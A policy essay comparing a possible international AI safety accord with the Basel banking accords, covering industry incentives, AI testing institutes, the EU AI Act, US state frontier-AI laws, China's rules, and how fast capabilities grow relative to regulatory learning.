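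Some companies seem to want limits on everyone. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for slower development, and Demis Hassabis has proposed a standards body. The day before the White House meeting, OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was pacing its progress. A company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals, so it has a strong reason to want a common rule.

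It is harder to tell whether AI companies would support a rule that slowed them down. Zuckerberg called the White House accord a start that the whole industry could accept, but a text that every rival can accept in a few days is unlikely to constrain any of them much. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks. Supporters of an accord can answer that the promises at least create auditors, board committees and written standards, which legislators could later make compulsory. If one country's legislators did so, its companies would have the same reason American banks had in 1986 to seek rules in other countries.

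### Regulators with skill, power and some independence

The Basel Committee has no legal power, but its member central banks can order banks to raise capital, and their officials usually keep their jobs when the government changes. Officials who negotiate an AI accord would need similar authority at home to keep their promises.

The closest match to the Basel Committee is the group of government bodies that test AI models. They formed an international network in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China was not a founding member. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. For its first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open-weight model from Meta. The signers of the Paris Call want such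 networks to make test results easier to compare. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and to build a public store of testing methods.

This is useful technical work, like bank supervisors' comparison of national definitions of capital between 1984 and 1987. But the network's members have much less power at home than those supervisors had. Britain set up its institute, now called the AI Security Institute, without legal power to demand models from companies, so it has tested them by agreement. The American institute works much the same way.

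Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand information, test a model itself and require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. The Commission has been able to fine these developers only since August 2026, so nobody yet knows how firmly it will act against a large American company whose government objects. The office is also less independent than the European Central Bank, because it answers to the Commission, which has many other reasons to stay on good terms with the US government.

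In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026) describe the newest ones.

| | In force | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
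| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

None of these laws sets a level of safety that a model must reach. Each developer writes its own framework and must publish it. Britain's Banking Act of 1979 was similarly vague in requiring "appropriate" capital, but the Bank of England decided what was appropriate. The Illinois audits could make the frameworks harder to ignore, though an auditor can only check a company against the standard the company has chosen.

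New York's penalties are small too. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which a company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in about every 26 minutes. But the EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide revenue would cost the same company $600 million, enough to change its plans.

In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He has put his own accord under a body he calls the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton's office knows a lot about foreign threats, but Trump can fire him and has promised not to hold the industry back. That would make it difficult for Clayton to tell an American company that its model had failed.

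China already has regulators with legal authority. Since 2023 its rules have required companies to pass a security assessment before they offer many kinds of generative AI to the public. Much of that assessment concerns political content, and the regulators are not independent of the government. Still, if China and the United States agreed on a test today, China could probably enforce it sooner.

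Supporters of an accord can fairly reply that bank regulators were once weak too. American regulators got clear legal power over capital only five years before the accord. State regulators can also take part in international bodies, as the state officials who regulate American insurance do in the International Association of Insurance Supervisors. New York has placed its new AI office inside the department that supervises banks and insurers, so some of its staff will know international supervision well. But the states can't control chip exports or speak for the country in talks with China, and an accord without the federal government would lack most of the leverage that made the 1987 agreement possible.

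### Time to learn from failure

Bank capital rules improved mainly because earlier ones failed. Each failure did damage, but banks reopened, governments borrowed to pay for it, and supervisors learned from it.

AI changes too quickly for that schedule. Researchers at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, timed people on software tasks, then estimated how long a task each model could complete with a 50% success rate. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), they found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The table applies that pace to some intervals from banking.

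| Interval in banking | Length | Growth in task length at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| British and American proposal to the committee's draft, 1987 | 11 months | 3 times |
| First draft of Basel II to its final text, 1999–2004 | 5 years | 380 times |
| Publication of Basel III to its completion, 2010–2017 | 7 years | 4,100 times |

A rule that took five years to write would probably describe models that no longer mattered, although the trend is unlikely to continue so neatly for seven years and the length of a programming task is an imperfect guide to danger. The supervisors who wrote Basel II worked too slowly for AI, though those of 1987 would have been fast enough.

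A more serious difficulty is that some AI failures could do irreversible harm. Esho and colleagues counted more than 150 systemic banking crises since 1970, so bank supervisors have had many chances to learn. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 50 serious AI failures did permanent damage on a huge scale. The chance of getting through ten serious failures without such damage would be about 82%, but the chance of getting through 150 would be about 5%. Even if most failures were survivable, AI regulators could not safely learn from as many of them as bank supervisors have.

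They could try to learn from smaller events. The signers of the Paris Call promised to share information about serious incidents and "precursor signals of serious harm", and China and the United States, though rivals, could do the same through their channel. The new state laws will produce a steady supply of reports. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that hacking incidents involving AI, like the recent ones, would have greater consequences as models improved. An accord could use such incidents as warnings if companies disclose them and a regulator can require every developer with the same weakness to make changes.

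However, near misses may not create enough political pressure. Bank regulators knew about the 364-day credit lines before 2007, but most countries tightened the rules only after the banks had lost money. *Scaling and Sustaining Standards* suggested in 2023 that an AI accord would be unlikely to succeed without serious but survivable accidents. The events of 2026 partly contradict this, because public fear brought together six companies and a president who dislikes regulation even though there had been no catastrophe. They made promises with dates but no penalties, which is more than bank regulators had after Herstatt failed but less than they had after Mexico stopped paying its debts.

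An AI accord could also reduce the danger of delays in updating its rules. Bank rules usually stay in force until members agree on new ones, so a country that benefits from a loophole can keep it by blocking reform. AI regulators could instead approve each model for six months at a time, based on the latest tests, and let the approval lapse if they couldn't agree on a new test. Developers would then bear the burden of delay and have a reason to help regulators agree. But they would also have a strong reason to oppose such a rule from the start, and as of 2026 no government with a leading AI company has proposed one.
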